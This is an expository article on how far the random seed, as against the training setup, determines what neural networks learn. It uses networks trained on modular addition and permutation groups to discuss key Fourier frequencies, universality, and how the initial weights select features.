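# What the training setup fixes and what the random seed decides in trained neural networks

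## What does it mean to say that a training outcome is lawful or left to chance?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program shows it examples, measures how wrong its answers are, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands of times. The program draws the weights' first values from a random number generator, and a single number, the random seed, determines which values the generator produces. An engineer can therefore train the same network twice, on the same data and with the same settings, changing only the seed.

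The two copies usually perform about equally well but are partly different inside. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) reports an early comparison of four copies of an image classifier, trained from different random starts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies ranked the right label first on between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images. The team then paired the neurons of one copy with those of another by how closely their activity was correlated. Some first-layer neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart, with a correlation close to 1, but for others the best available match reached only about 0.3.

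### The training setup and the random seed

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a training system into its architecture (the layout of the network), its data, its task (the error that training should reduce) and its learning rule. The learning rule includes the hyperparameters, which are settings a person chooses before training, such as the size of each step, and a recipe for the initial weights. The recipe is part of the training setup, but the seed determines the particular numbers drawn from it.

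For example, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with 512 hidden neurons. They used 30 per cent of all possible questions as training data and ran 40,000 passes with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. These choices make up the training setup, so if someone copies them, only the random seed can still differ.

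The seed controls different things in different experiments. For an ordinary network, *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists the initial weights, the shuffling of the data before each pass, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), where the networks learn to act on a series of maps, the seed also fixes the order of the maps and the random draws used to choose each action. In many experiments, the seed also decides which examples are used for training and which are held back for testing. Nanda and colleagues used all their training examples at every step, so data order didn't matter, and the seed could affect only the initial weights and which 30 per cent of the examples were used for training.

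Varying just one of these sources of randomness can produce about as much variation between runs as varying all of them, so their effects do not add up. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for initial weights, data order and data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). With all three varying, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.160 percentage points. With only the initial weights varying, it was 0.158. Summers and Dinneen had found the same pattern in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) and traced it to instability. They changed one weight in an image classifier by the smallest amount that the computer can represent. After three passes through the training data, the altered copy had an accuracy of 41 per cent and the original 31. Both finished near 90 per cent,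 but across many such runs the one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as a new seed.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, repeated the idea with all other noise removed. Nudging a single weight early in training reliably made two otherwise identical runs diverge, but the effect shrank quickly when the nudge came later. Summers and Dinneen had found a slower decline, as randomness introduced only after 50 of 500 passes still produced almost the full spread in accuracy. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Summers and Dinneen kept adding fresh randomness from that point on, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once and checked whether both copies still settled into the same region of low error.

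Because training is so sensitive, the hardware can also affect the outcome. Graphics processors save time by letting the order of some operations vary, which changes the rounding in the last digits. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on an ordinary processor were identical once the experimenters had removed every source of randomness, but on a graphics processor the weights diverged within 100 steps. Summers and Dinneen could turn this variation off, which reduced speed by about 15 per cent, but they could not control it with a seed. Many projects leave it on, so the seed alone does not determine their final weights. For *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), the researchers set the seed to 42 throughout but did not enforce deterministic operations, and they noted that a rerun on another system need not give the same weights.

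### Modular addition and the circular code

Much of the evidence about seeds comes from a task simple enough for researchers to work out what a trained network computes. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, as on a clock face with p hours. Networks that learn it tend to place the numbers on circles. The number t sits at the point

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)),

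where the whole number k is the frequency: it says how many times the numbers 0 to p−1 wind round the circle. Adding two numbers becomes adding two angles, and full turns drop out of the angle just as multiples of p drop out of the remainder.

With p = 7, the sum 5 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency 1, the two numbers are at 5/7 and 4/7 of a turn. These add up to 9/7, the same point as 2/7, which is the position of the number 2. At frequency 3, the number 5 is at 15/7 turns, or 1/7, and the number 4 is at 12/7, or 5/7. These add up to 6/7, which is the position of the number 2 at this frequency. Every frequency k from 1 to 6 gives the right answer. Frequencies k and p−k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so a prime p above 2 has (p−1)/2 different circles, or 56 for the p = 113 that Nanda and colleagues used.

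The arithmetic gives no reason to use one of these circles over another. A trained network relies on a few of them, its key frequencies, which differ from seed to seed. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues they were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and in another run they were 2, 9, 19 and 31.

### Five levels of description

Whether those two runs came out "the same" depends on how finely one describes them. Five levels are enough for most of the disputes.

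| Level | Two networks match if they share | In modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | every number, in the same position | the complete list of weights |
| Features | the quantities that they compute inside | circles at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 |
| Algorithm | the whole procedure, parts included | add angles on exactly those circles and read off the answer |
| Algorithm class | the steps, whatever parts fill them | add angles on some small set of circles and read off the answer |
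| Input-output behaviour | the outputs for the same inputs | the answer to each sum |

These levels are only roughly ordered from fine to coarse. Two networks could compute the same circles but combine them differently, and researchers disagree about how much two procedures can differ before they count as two algorithms. Networks with identical weights do match at every other level, but comparing weights is the least informative comparison, for a reason that has little to do with learning.

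Consider a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x),

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, vⱼ is its outgoing weight, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Exchange neurons 1 and 2 together with their weights. The list of weights has changed and the sum has not, so the network gives the same output for every input. With 512 hidden neurons there are 512! such orderings, a number of more than 1,100 digits. Random initialization treats all positions alike, so chance alone settles which neuron ends up doing which job. Weights are contingent in this trivial sense even when two networks are the same machine with its parts in a different order.

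A fair comparison must first remove differences in ordering. Li and colleagues did this by matching neurons according to their activity. Some matches remained weak, so reordering explains only part of the difference between seeds. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use a related method for language models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. For each attention head (a component that determines which earlier words to draw on), they search the same layer of the other network for the head that behaves most like it.

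Two training runs can have the same input-output behaviour in one sense but not another. They can match in accuracy but differ on individual examples, or agree on every answer but differ in the scores behind it. The image classifiers of Summers and Dinneen differed in accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, yet two copies with different initial weights disagreed on 10.7 per cent of the test images. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learned modular addition from one fixed set of training examples, so seeds differed only in initial weights. The raw scores they gave the possible answers correlated at just 0.446 from one seed to the next.

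### Fixed, varying, and varying with a fixed distribution

A training outcome is *lawful* at a chosen level of description if the trained network's description at that level is the same for every seed, so that the training setup alone fixes it. It is *contingent* if the description varies with the seed. Whether an outcome is lawful or contingent therefore depends on both the level of description and the setup. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads agree considerably better across seeds when training includes a suitable form of weight decay, so a hyperparameter can change how much depends on the seed.

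In a third case, between these two, an outcome varies from seed to seed but the probabilities of its possible values stay fixed, as with a die. The seed distribution is the probability of each outcome when one setup is trained with many seeds. Every setup has one, since drawing seeds at random must give some spread of results, but it becomes interesting when its shape can be described and reproduced with new seeds. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with 50 seeds on a task related to modular addition, combining reorderings of five objects. Two of the available building blocks appeared most often, and one never appeared. A similar regularity can occur within a single network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes networks in which each neuron ends up with one frequency, seemingly at random,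 while the neurons together spread evenly over all the available frequencies.

It is hard to establish that an outcome is the same for every seed, because experimenters train only a handful. If five seeds agree, the usual 95 per cent confidence level rules out only exceptions that would occur in more than about 45 per cent of runs. If fifty seeds agree, the bound falls to about 6 per cent. A result seen in all of five runs is therefore better described as common than as fixed.

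Variation can mislead in the other direction. *Memory or a Clock?* separates real differences between seeds from evaluation noise, which is the variation in one network's scores when the test involves chance. A difference between two setups also means little until we know how much the results of a single setup vary between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first compared training recipes for a language model without checking this, then reran one recipe with only the seed changed. The spread in results was about twice the error bar that people usually quote.

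### Strong and weak universality

The older name for this question is universality. Li and colleagues asked whether networks from different random starts learn "radically different sets of features" that perform alike, or largely the same features, which they called *convergent learning*. Their answer was mixed. Five years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed more boldly that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They used "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activity, often a single neuron, and "circuit" to mean a set of features plus the weights that connect them. They had found neurons that detect curves in four families of vision network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that if the strongest form of the claim held, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features", but they also allowed that only some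 lessons might carry over from one model to the next.

*Zoom In* makes a broader claim than one about seeds alone, since it also covers different architectures and different data. If the claim failed across architectures, that would leave open whether the seed matters. It is more damaging if the claim fails between networks that differ only in their seed, because nothing else could explain the difference.

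Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. *Strong universality* is the claim that networks trained in similar ways all learn the same features and circuits. *Weak universality* is the claim that they share underlying principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. In terms of the five levels, if only the seed changes, strong universality implies that the features and algorithm are lawful, while weak universality implies that the algorithm class is lawful and the features are contingent. The weak version leaves unclear whether "somewhat arbitrary" means patternless or drawn from a stable distribution, and researchers would need to study those two cases quite differently.

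Bali and colleagues still describe the choice between strong and weak universality as unresolved. Part of the difficulty is that the answer depends on what counts as a match. Earlier work had presented some networks as a counterexample, with unrelated circuits for modular addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these networks share a common geometry. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), networks trained from two seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, meaning that the raw directions differ but a suitable rotation of the whole space aligns them. Someone who counts rotated features as the same will find strong universality in a pair of networks where a stricter reader finds only the weak kind.

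## What stays the same and what changes when only the seed changes?

The answer is unusually exact for modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues worked out the complete procedure their network uses. They also trained four more networks that differed only in the seed. All five networks add angles on a few circles, but each uses a different set of circles.

### The score of an answer

A trained network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. Write w for 2πk/p, the angle between neighbouring numbers t and t + 1 at frequency k. The first layer converts a and b into their positions on each key circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb). The middle layers multiply these coordinates to obtain the position of the sum:

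cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The output layers compare this position with the position of each candidate c:

cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

Adding up the results for all key frequencies gives the score

S(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p),

with one term for each key frequency k. In a real network the terms also have somewhat unequal weights. Researchers call this procedure the Clock, to distinguish it from the Pizza, which averages the circular codes instead of multiplying them.

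If c is the right answer, a+b−c is a multiple of p, so every angle in the sum is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1, its maximum. If c is wrong and p is prime, every cosine is less than 1. The sum is therefore largest for the right answer, whichever frequencies it includes.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would barely beat the others. With p = 113, the correct answer scores 1 at any single frequency, and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 0.998. At frequency 14, this is the answer that is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two frequencies puts it far behind the correct answer. An answer off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96), but adding frequency 52 lowers its total. Nanda and colleagues give this as the reason their networks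 use several frequencies.

The formula describes the main network well. A weighted sum of the formula's five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with this sum, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on unseen questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So the remaining 5 per cent was slightly harmful noise, not a second method the formula had missed.

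### Five seeds, five sets of frequencies

As noted above, the main run ended with key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and another run ended with 2, 9, 19 and 31. The remaining three runs ended with 40, 44 and 53; with 31, 45, 49 and 52; and with 17, 32, 42 and 51. In each of the four runs other than the main one, deleting the key frequencies from the scores made the network worse than blind guessing, while deleting everything else improved it.

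There are 56 possible frequencies, which allow 3,819,816 different sets of five, 367,290 sets of four and 27,720 sets of three. Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) appeared in two runs each. Drawing five sets of these sizes at random from the 56 would produce about 2.8 such repeats on average. These runs therefore show no sign of a preference for particular frequencies, although five runs would be unlikely to reveal a mild one.

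All five networks first memorized the training examples and only much later began to answer new questions correctly, a delay known as *grokking*. Every run finished memorizing after roughly 1,400 passes, but the later phases came at different times. Chughtai and colleagues saw a larger difference between two runs of the same setup on the reordering task. One network generalized in one stage, while the other improved, stalled, and improved again once it had formed an additional component around pass 100,000.

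### What the choice of frequencies changes

If every set of frequencies gives the right answer, it may seem not to matter which set a network has. A small case shows where it does matter. Take p = 11, which has five circles, and suppose that a network uses two of them with equal weight. The score of an answer then depends only on how far off it is:

| Answer off by | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
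| Frequencies 1 and 3 | 2.00 | 0.70 | −0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −1.61 |
| Frequencies 2 and 5 | 2.00 | −0.54 | 0.19 | −1.61 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 1.26 | −0.24 | −1.10 | −0.80 | −0.12 |

All three networks answer every question correctly. With frequencies 1 and 3, the right answer scores 1.30 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 1. With frequencies 2 and 5, the margin is also 1.30, but the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 5. With frequencies 1 and 2, the margin is only 0.74.

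The first two rows contain the same numbers in a different order. Doubling 1 and 3 gives 2 and 6, and frequency 6 traces the same circle as 5, so the second network treats an error of d exactly as the first treats an error of 2d. For example, an error of 5 in the second network corresponds to an error of 10 in the first, which is one step short of a full turn of 11. Using other multipliers in the same way sorts all ten possible pairs into two families of five. One family has a lead of 1.30 and the other 0.74, and within a family each pair has a different closest competitor.

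Coarser rounding or damage to a few neurons would disturb the scores slightly. A network with frequencies 1 and 2 would then start making mistakes sooner than the other two. A network with 1 and 3 would most often miss by 1, and a network with 2 and 5 would most often miss by 5. Two seeds can thus produce networks that are equally accurate, because the procedure determines the answer, but that differ in how much disturbance they tolerate and which mistake they make most often, because those depend on the frequencies.

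Two networks can agree on every answer and still have scores with a correlation of zero. This happens when both follow the formula exactly and share no frequency, because cosines at different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full cycle. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* learned addition with p = 31, which allows 15 frequencies, and needed between six and seven on average to recover 95 per cent of their test accuracy. Two sets of that size will usually overlap in part, which helps to explain why the networks' scores agreed only partly from seed to seed.

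The cosine formula also fit less closely there than in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. It explained 57 per cent of the variance in the scores, but once fitted, it gave the correct answer to every held-out question on its own. The researchers checked whether the unexplained part was a second procedure common to all seeds. Its correlation between initializations was only 0.235, so most of it seems to be specific to each run.

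### From addition to other groups

Addition on a clock face is an example of a *group*, a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. The reorderings of five objects form another group, called S5, with 120 members. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to every member, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The basic representations of clock addition are rotations, one for each frequency. In other groups, the basic representations play the role that frequencies play in addition.

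Chughtai and colleagues used this to test whether the pattern holds beyond addition. They trained networks on seven groups, with four seeds for each group in each of two architectures. One was the transformer that Nanda and colleagues used, and the other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without attention. Chughtai and colleagues reported that all 56 networks followed the same procedure, converting both inputs into matrices, multiplying the matrices, and giving the highest score to the answer whose matrix matched the product. In every setup, the representations that a network relied on accounted for an average of at least 93 per cent of the variance in its input and output matrices. Researchers still dispute what networks trained on groups compute, but the tallies of representations do not depend on the answer.

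The researchers trained 50 MLPs on S5 with different seeds. The group has six basic representations apart from a trivial one that treats all members alike. The networks most often learned "sign", which records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and "standard", which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Three more, one with 4 × 4 matrices and two with 5 × 5, appeared less often and at about the same rate as each other. The sixth, with 6 × 6 matrices, never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, usually sign and standard, but some learned more.

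These results count against strong universality and support weak universality. They also show that networks are more likely to learn some representations than others. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with small matrices more often than those with large ones. The networks tended to do so, but not consistently. They often learned unnecessary 5 × 5 representations, and they learned the standard representation more often than its equally large 4 × 4 counterpart, even though the counterpart performs better for the same total size of weights.

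How much the seed can change a network's features also depends on the architecture. On the reorderings of six objects, all four transformers used the same 5 × 5 representation, three of them together with sign and one by itself. The four MLPs trained on the same task used three to five representations each, and no two had the same set.

### How many parts, and what ties them together

The number of key frequencies varies between seeds, within a range that depends on the training setup. The first five rows below come from Nanda and colleagues, and the last two come from Chughtai and colleagues.

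| Setup | Circles available | Runs | Key frequencies per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, p = 113 | 56 | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Transformer, p = 109 | 54 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Transformer, p = 53, stronger weight decay | 26 | 5 | 3 to 4 |
| Transformer, p = 113, dropout of 50 per cent in place of weight decay | 56 | 3 | 5 to 7 |
| Transformer, p = 113, dropout of 20 per cent in place of weight decay | 56 | 3 | 8 to 9 |
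| Transformer, p = 113, more training data and longer training | 56 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| MLP, p = 113 | 56 | 4 | 10 to 15 |

Someone who knows the setup can therefore roughly predict how many frequencies a new seed will produce, but can hardly predict which ones. The counts for the MLPs need some caution because Chughtai and colleagues counted a representation as key if its correlation with the network's scores exceeded 0.005, a threshold low enough to include faint components.

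Many frequencies in the MLP lists appear together with their doubles. The second run contains 7 and 14, 22 and 44, 25 and 50, 24 and 48, and also 36 and 41, since 72 and 41 trace the same circle. Across the four runs, 27 of the 49 listed frequencies have their double in the same list, while random draws would give about ten. Among the nine runs above, no transformer trained with p = 113 and weight decay has such a pair. The doubles probably appear because the neurons in the MLPs cut off negative values, and a wave that loses its lower half contains a component at twice its frequency. If so, the seed sets fewer frequencies independently in an MLP than the length of the list suggests, because some entries follow from others.

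Recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward, show a firmer relation of this kind. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks on addition with p = 113 and found the same Fourier procedure. In every run, the output matrix's rank (its number of significant components) was exactly twice the number of frequencies. The main network used six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) and had rank 12, so 12 independent directions were enough for full accuracy, although the layer had room for 256. Further runs used 6 to 8 frequencies.

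A position on a circle has two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so any matrix that stores only the chosen circles must have a rank of twice their number. This ratio confirms that these matrices hold little besides the circles, and it stays fixed while the rank and the number of circles vary. Nanda and colleagues found the same ratio in their main transformer, where the matrix that turns neuron activity into scores had a rank of about 10 for five frequencies.

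The recurrent result has two limits. The further runs varied both the seed and the share of questions used for training, from 30 to 70 per cent, so the range of 6 to 8 is not the effect of the seed alone. The rule covers the input and output matrices and the one that feeds inputs into the recurrent layer, but not the matrix that carries the summary from step to step, which needed 32 components in the main network.

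Rangamani also removed frequencies from the output matrix of the main network. Removing any single one left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. Removing them one after another had no effect for the first two, but accuracy fell to 87.3 per cent after the third, 28.3 after the fourth and 6.2 after the fifth. This network therefore doesn't depend on any single frequency, as one would expect if each merely adds to the lead of the right answer.

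The number of neurons a network uses depends more on the training setup than on the seed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* measures this number with an effective count, which is 100 if 100 neurons have equally strong outgoing weights and all the others have none. With a standard training rule, the count was about 154 out of 256 neurons. Across five seeds, the share was between 59 and 67 per cent when the networks began to generalize, and it changed little afterwards. When the researchers altered the rule so that each neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the count rose to 254. The networks' scores, however, differed about as much between training rules as between seeds under one rule.

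In some setups, the network learns every available frequency, so the set is the same whatever the seed. Chance only determines which neuron gets which frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network with 512 neurons trained on addition with p = 23. Each neuron settles on one frequency, and together they cover all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports the same coverage for networks trained on every possible question. If all frequencies have equal weight, every wrong answer has exactly the same score, so no error is more likely than another.

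### How many seeds support "always"?

Nanda and colleagues found the same procedure in five runs out of five, so the 45 per cent bound given earlier applies to them. To derive it, suppose that a fraction q of all seeds would produce an exception. The chance that n independent runs contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

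q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all in agreement | Exceptions could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53 per cent of runs |
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 50 | 5.8 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |

The same bound applies to outcomes that were never observed. The 6 × 6 representation of S5 did not appear in any of 50 runs, but it could still occur at a rate of one run in 20.

Pooling runs from different setups lowers the bound on the rate of exceptions. All 56 networks in Chughtai and colleagues' study used the procedure they describe, which gives a bound of 5.2 per cent if every group and architecture has the same rate of exceptions. Without that assumption, each setup has only its own four seeds as evidence, and a single unusual setup could go unnoticed. The pooled figure is good evidence that exceptions are rare across small networks of this type, but weak evidence about any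 one setup.

Nanda and colleagues also limit the claim to models that were trained with weight decay and that generalize correctly. With p = 53 and the original weight decay, none of their networks generalized, so these runs do not count as exceptions. Chughtai and colleagues varied the width of their MLPs on S5 from 32 to 256 neurons. They found the procedure in all the networks that generalized, but narrow networks often failed to generalize.

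The number of runs that agree depends on how agreement is defined. In the 16 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on clock addition, with p = 113 or 118, their formula explains between 93 and 99 per cent of the variance in the scores. In the 40 networks trained on other groups, it explains between 25 and 85 per cent. They attribute the shortfall to neurons that can only approximate a matrix product. In the S5 network they studied most closely, removing the unexplained part of the scores did not increase the loss, which makes their reading plausible for this one network. But if agreement required the formula to explain 90 per cent of the variance, only the 16 clock-addition networks would count as agreeing, instead of all 56.

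## How does the seed select the frequencies?

Any set of key frequencies can give the right answers, but each network uses only a particular few. If p is prime, the training setup normally cannot favour one frequency over another, because renaming the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. The random draws must therefore determine which frequencies the network uses, and experiments and theory since 2023 explain much of how this happens.

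### Why every frequency has the same chance

The argument is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Suppose we pick a whole number u from 1 to p − 1 and rename every number t as the remainder of ut after division by p. With p = 7 and u = 3, the numbers 5 and 4 become 1 and 5, and their sum, 2, becomes 6, which is still correct because 1 + 5 = 6. Since ua + ub = u(a + b), this works for every u, and the renamed addition table contains the same sums as the original.

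Renaming the numbers changes the frequencies. Suppose a network places the number t at the angle 2πkt/p. If every t receives the weights that belonged to ut, its angle becomes 2πkut/p, so the frequency changes from k to ku. With p = 113, for example, u = 59 turns frequency 14 into frequency 35, because 14 × 59 = 826, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 113. When p is prime, such a u exists for any two frequencies.

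Standard recipes draw the initial weights of all numbers independently from one distribution, so a renamed start is exactly as probable as the original. Gradient descent, its common variant Adam and weight decay all apply the same formula to every weight. A renamed start therefore leads to the renamed result, as long as the training examples are renamed too. Renaming the examples gives the same set if training uses the whole table, and an equally probable set if the seed picks the examples at random.

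For every random start that leads to frequency 14, there is thus an equally probable one that leads to frequency 35, so all frequencies must be equally likely to become key frequencies. The five main runs of Nanda and colleagues used four of the 56 frequencies on average, which suggests a probability of about 7 per cent for each.

Sets of frequencies need not be equally probable, because renaming changes all of a network's frequencies at once. Multiplying by 59 turns the set 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 into 8, 17, 31, 35 and 46, so these two sets are equally probable. Renaming groups the possible sets of five into 68,211 families of 56 equally probable sets, but training could favour some families over others. In the earlier example with p = 11, a setup might produce pairs with a lead of 1.30 more often than pairs with a lead of 0.74, even if each of the five frequencies were equally common.

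Without randomness, the network could not end up using only a few frequencies. If all numbers started with identical weights and training used the whole table, renaming the numbers would not change the starting network, so it could not change the trained network either. But renaming does change a network that uses only some of the frequencies. Selecting them therefore requires some randomness, and is an example of what physicists call symmetry breaking.

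The argument also requires the training examples to be either the whole table or a fresh random selection for each run. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses a fixed selection. Renaming would turn it into a different one, so this part of the setup might favour certain frequencies in every run, whatever the seed.

If p is not prime, renaming the numbers can't turn every frequency into every other. With p = 15, multiplying by 3 sends 0, 5 and 10 all to 0, so it is not a renaming. A multiplier gives a renaming only if it shares no factor with 15, and such a multiplier leaves the common factors of k and 15 unchanged. The seven frequencies therefore form three groups: 1, 2, 4 and 7; 3 and 6; and 5 alone. Frequency 5 puts the fifteen numbers at only three points, so a network using only that frequency couldn't distinguish 0 from 3. A setup could easily favour one of these groups.

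The same limit applies to the reorderings of five objects. Every renaming that preserves how reorderings combine turns each basic representation into an equivalent version of itself. So the argument gives no reason to expect equal tallies for different representations, and the uneven tallies that Chughtai and colleagues found do not contradict it.

### What a strong start is worth

The symmetry argument shows that the random draws decide, but not which feature of them matters. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, investigated this with p = 59, which has 29 circles. Their networks first convert each number t into an embedding E_t, a list of 128 learned values, and then pass the two embeddings to an MLP. The researchers measured the strength, or *signal*, of each frequency in the embeddings as

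signal(k) = |Σ E_t · exp(−2πikt/p)|²,

with one term for each number t. In a random embedding, all 29 signals are of roughly similar size. After training, only three to five circles had a substantial signal, and the researchers described these as the survivors.

For each of 10 initial embeddings, they then trained 50 networks, each with new initial MLP weights and a new random split of the data. The surviving frequencies varied even among networks with the same initial embedding, so the embedding does not determine the outcome alone. But it strongly affects which frequencies are likely to survive. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85.

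The correlation might have some other cause, so the researchers also changed the signals directly. They enlarged or shrank one frequency in the initial embedding, left the others unchanged, and trained as usual. A frequency well above the average survived in nearly 100 per cent of runs, and one well below it rarely survived. They also built embeddings with only two strong frequencies and almost nothing of the other 27. The stronger of the two always survived, but sometimes the second-strongest disappeared and a frequency that had been nearly absent grew. These interventions are the best evidence that the initial signal is a cause of survival, and they are also evidence that it is not the only cause.

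Ding and colleagues also found that frequencies with a favourable change in signal during the first four steps were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the early signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will disappear would be correct 83 to 90 per cent of the time. The classifier may have done no better than this unless its data contained equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

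The researchers also trained a network normally, noted its two strongest final frequencies, and retrained it from the same initial embedding with all other frequencies removed. The network learned the task with just these two circles, and its loss on unseen questions fell to about 10⁻⁷. When they kept two randomly chosen frequencies instead, the network had difficulty learning the task and ended up with at least three circles. When they kept only one frequency, even the one that had finished strongest, other circles grew back from zero.

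The frequencies also affect one another's growth. Ding and colleagues modeled the frequencies' signals over the first 1,000 steps with equations in which each signal's growth depends on the current size of the others, and the equations closely matched the measured curves. Some pairs of frequencies promoted each other's growth and others hindered it, so a frequency's chance of being selected depends partly on which other frequencies are strong.

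### How one frequency takes over a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* offers a mechanism at a smaller scale, inside the individual neuron. Its networks have no shared embedding. Each neuron has its own input weight for every number and its own output weight for every answer. At the start, these are two lists of p random values, and any such list is a sum of waves, one for each frequency, plus a constant. For frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, the neuron's weights contain

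input wave: α cos(wt + φ)

output wave: β cos(wc + ψ).

The magnitudes α and β measure how much of the frequency is present, and the phases φ and ψ measure how far each wave is shifted.

The theory assumes neurons that square their input. For the numbers a and b, squaring the sum of the two input waves produces several terms, one of which is α² cos(w(a+b) + 2φ). This is the useful term, since it depends on the sum. The output wave fits it best if ψ = 2φ, so the researchers define the phase mismatch as D = 2φ − ψ. While all weights are small, the magnitudes change approximately as

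dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

and the mismatch rotates towards zero at a speed proportional to sin D.

If the two waves match, cos D is 1 and the frequency grows at the full rate. If they are a quarter turn apart, the frequency doesn't grow, but the mismatch shrinks quickly. If they are more than a quarter turn apart, the magnitudes decrease until the rotation brings the waves within a quarter turn of each other. A better match speeds up the growth, and the larger magnitudes then speed up the rotation. For a frequency whose two magnitudes start out equal, sin D has fallen to one fourteenth of its initial value by the time the output magnitude has doubled.

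These equations contain no term that links one frequency to another, so all frequencies in the neuron grow side by side. One still ends up far ahead, because the growth rate depends on a product of two magnitudes. The simplest equation with this property is dx/dt = x², whose solution is x(t) = 1/(1/x₀ − t) for a starting value x₀. Two starting values that differ by 10 per cent develop as follows:

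| Time | Start of 1.0 | Start of 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

Under ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = x, the ratio would have stayed at 1.1. The equations hold only while the weights are small, so the weights of a real network do not grow without limit. But a small initial advantage can turn into near-total dominance before the equations stop applying.

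The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism and prove a version of it in Corollary 6.1. In any given neuron, the frequency with the smallest initial mismatch comes to dominate the others, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. The proof assumes squaring neurons, training on the whole table, continuous gradient descent and small initial weights. It also assumes that every frequency starts with the same magnitude, but in ordinary random weights some frequencies start larger than others.

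In the paper's experiments, a larger initial magnitude also helps, though the corollary does not cover this. The effect does follow from the equations when two frequencies have the same mismatch. If one has magnitudes twice as large, it develops in the same way but in half the time. Neither result gives a simple rule for a neuron in which one frequency has the larger magnitude and another has the better match.

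This mechanism can help explain why using the same embedding in each run did not determine which frequencies survived in the experiments of Ding and colleagues. The embedding determines how much of each frequency is present at the start, but how well the waves match also depends on the later weights, which the researchers redrew for each run. The early change in signal may partly reflect this match. The networks in these experiments have more layers and a shared embedding, so the single-neuron equations apply to them only loosely.

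The analysis assumes that waves are the right components to look at, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive them from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. If the first number is a, the answer is always the second number shifted by a. Waves are the only patterns that every such shift leaves unchanged apart from a constant factor. The leading terms of the training equations therefore separate into one small system for each frequency.

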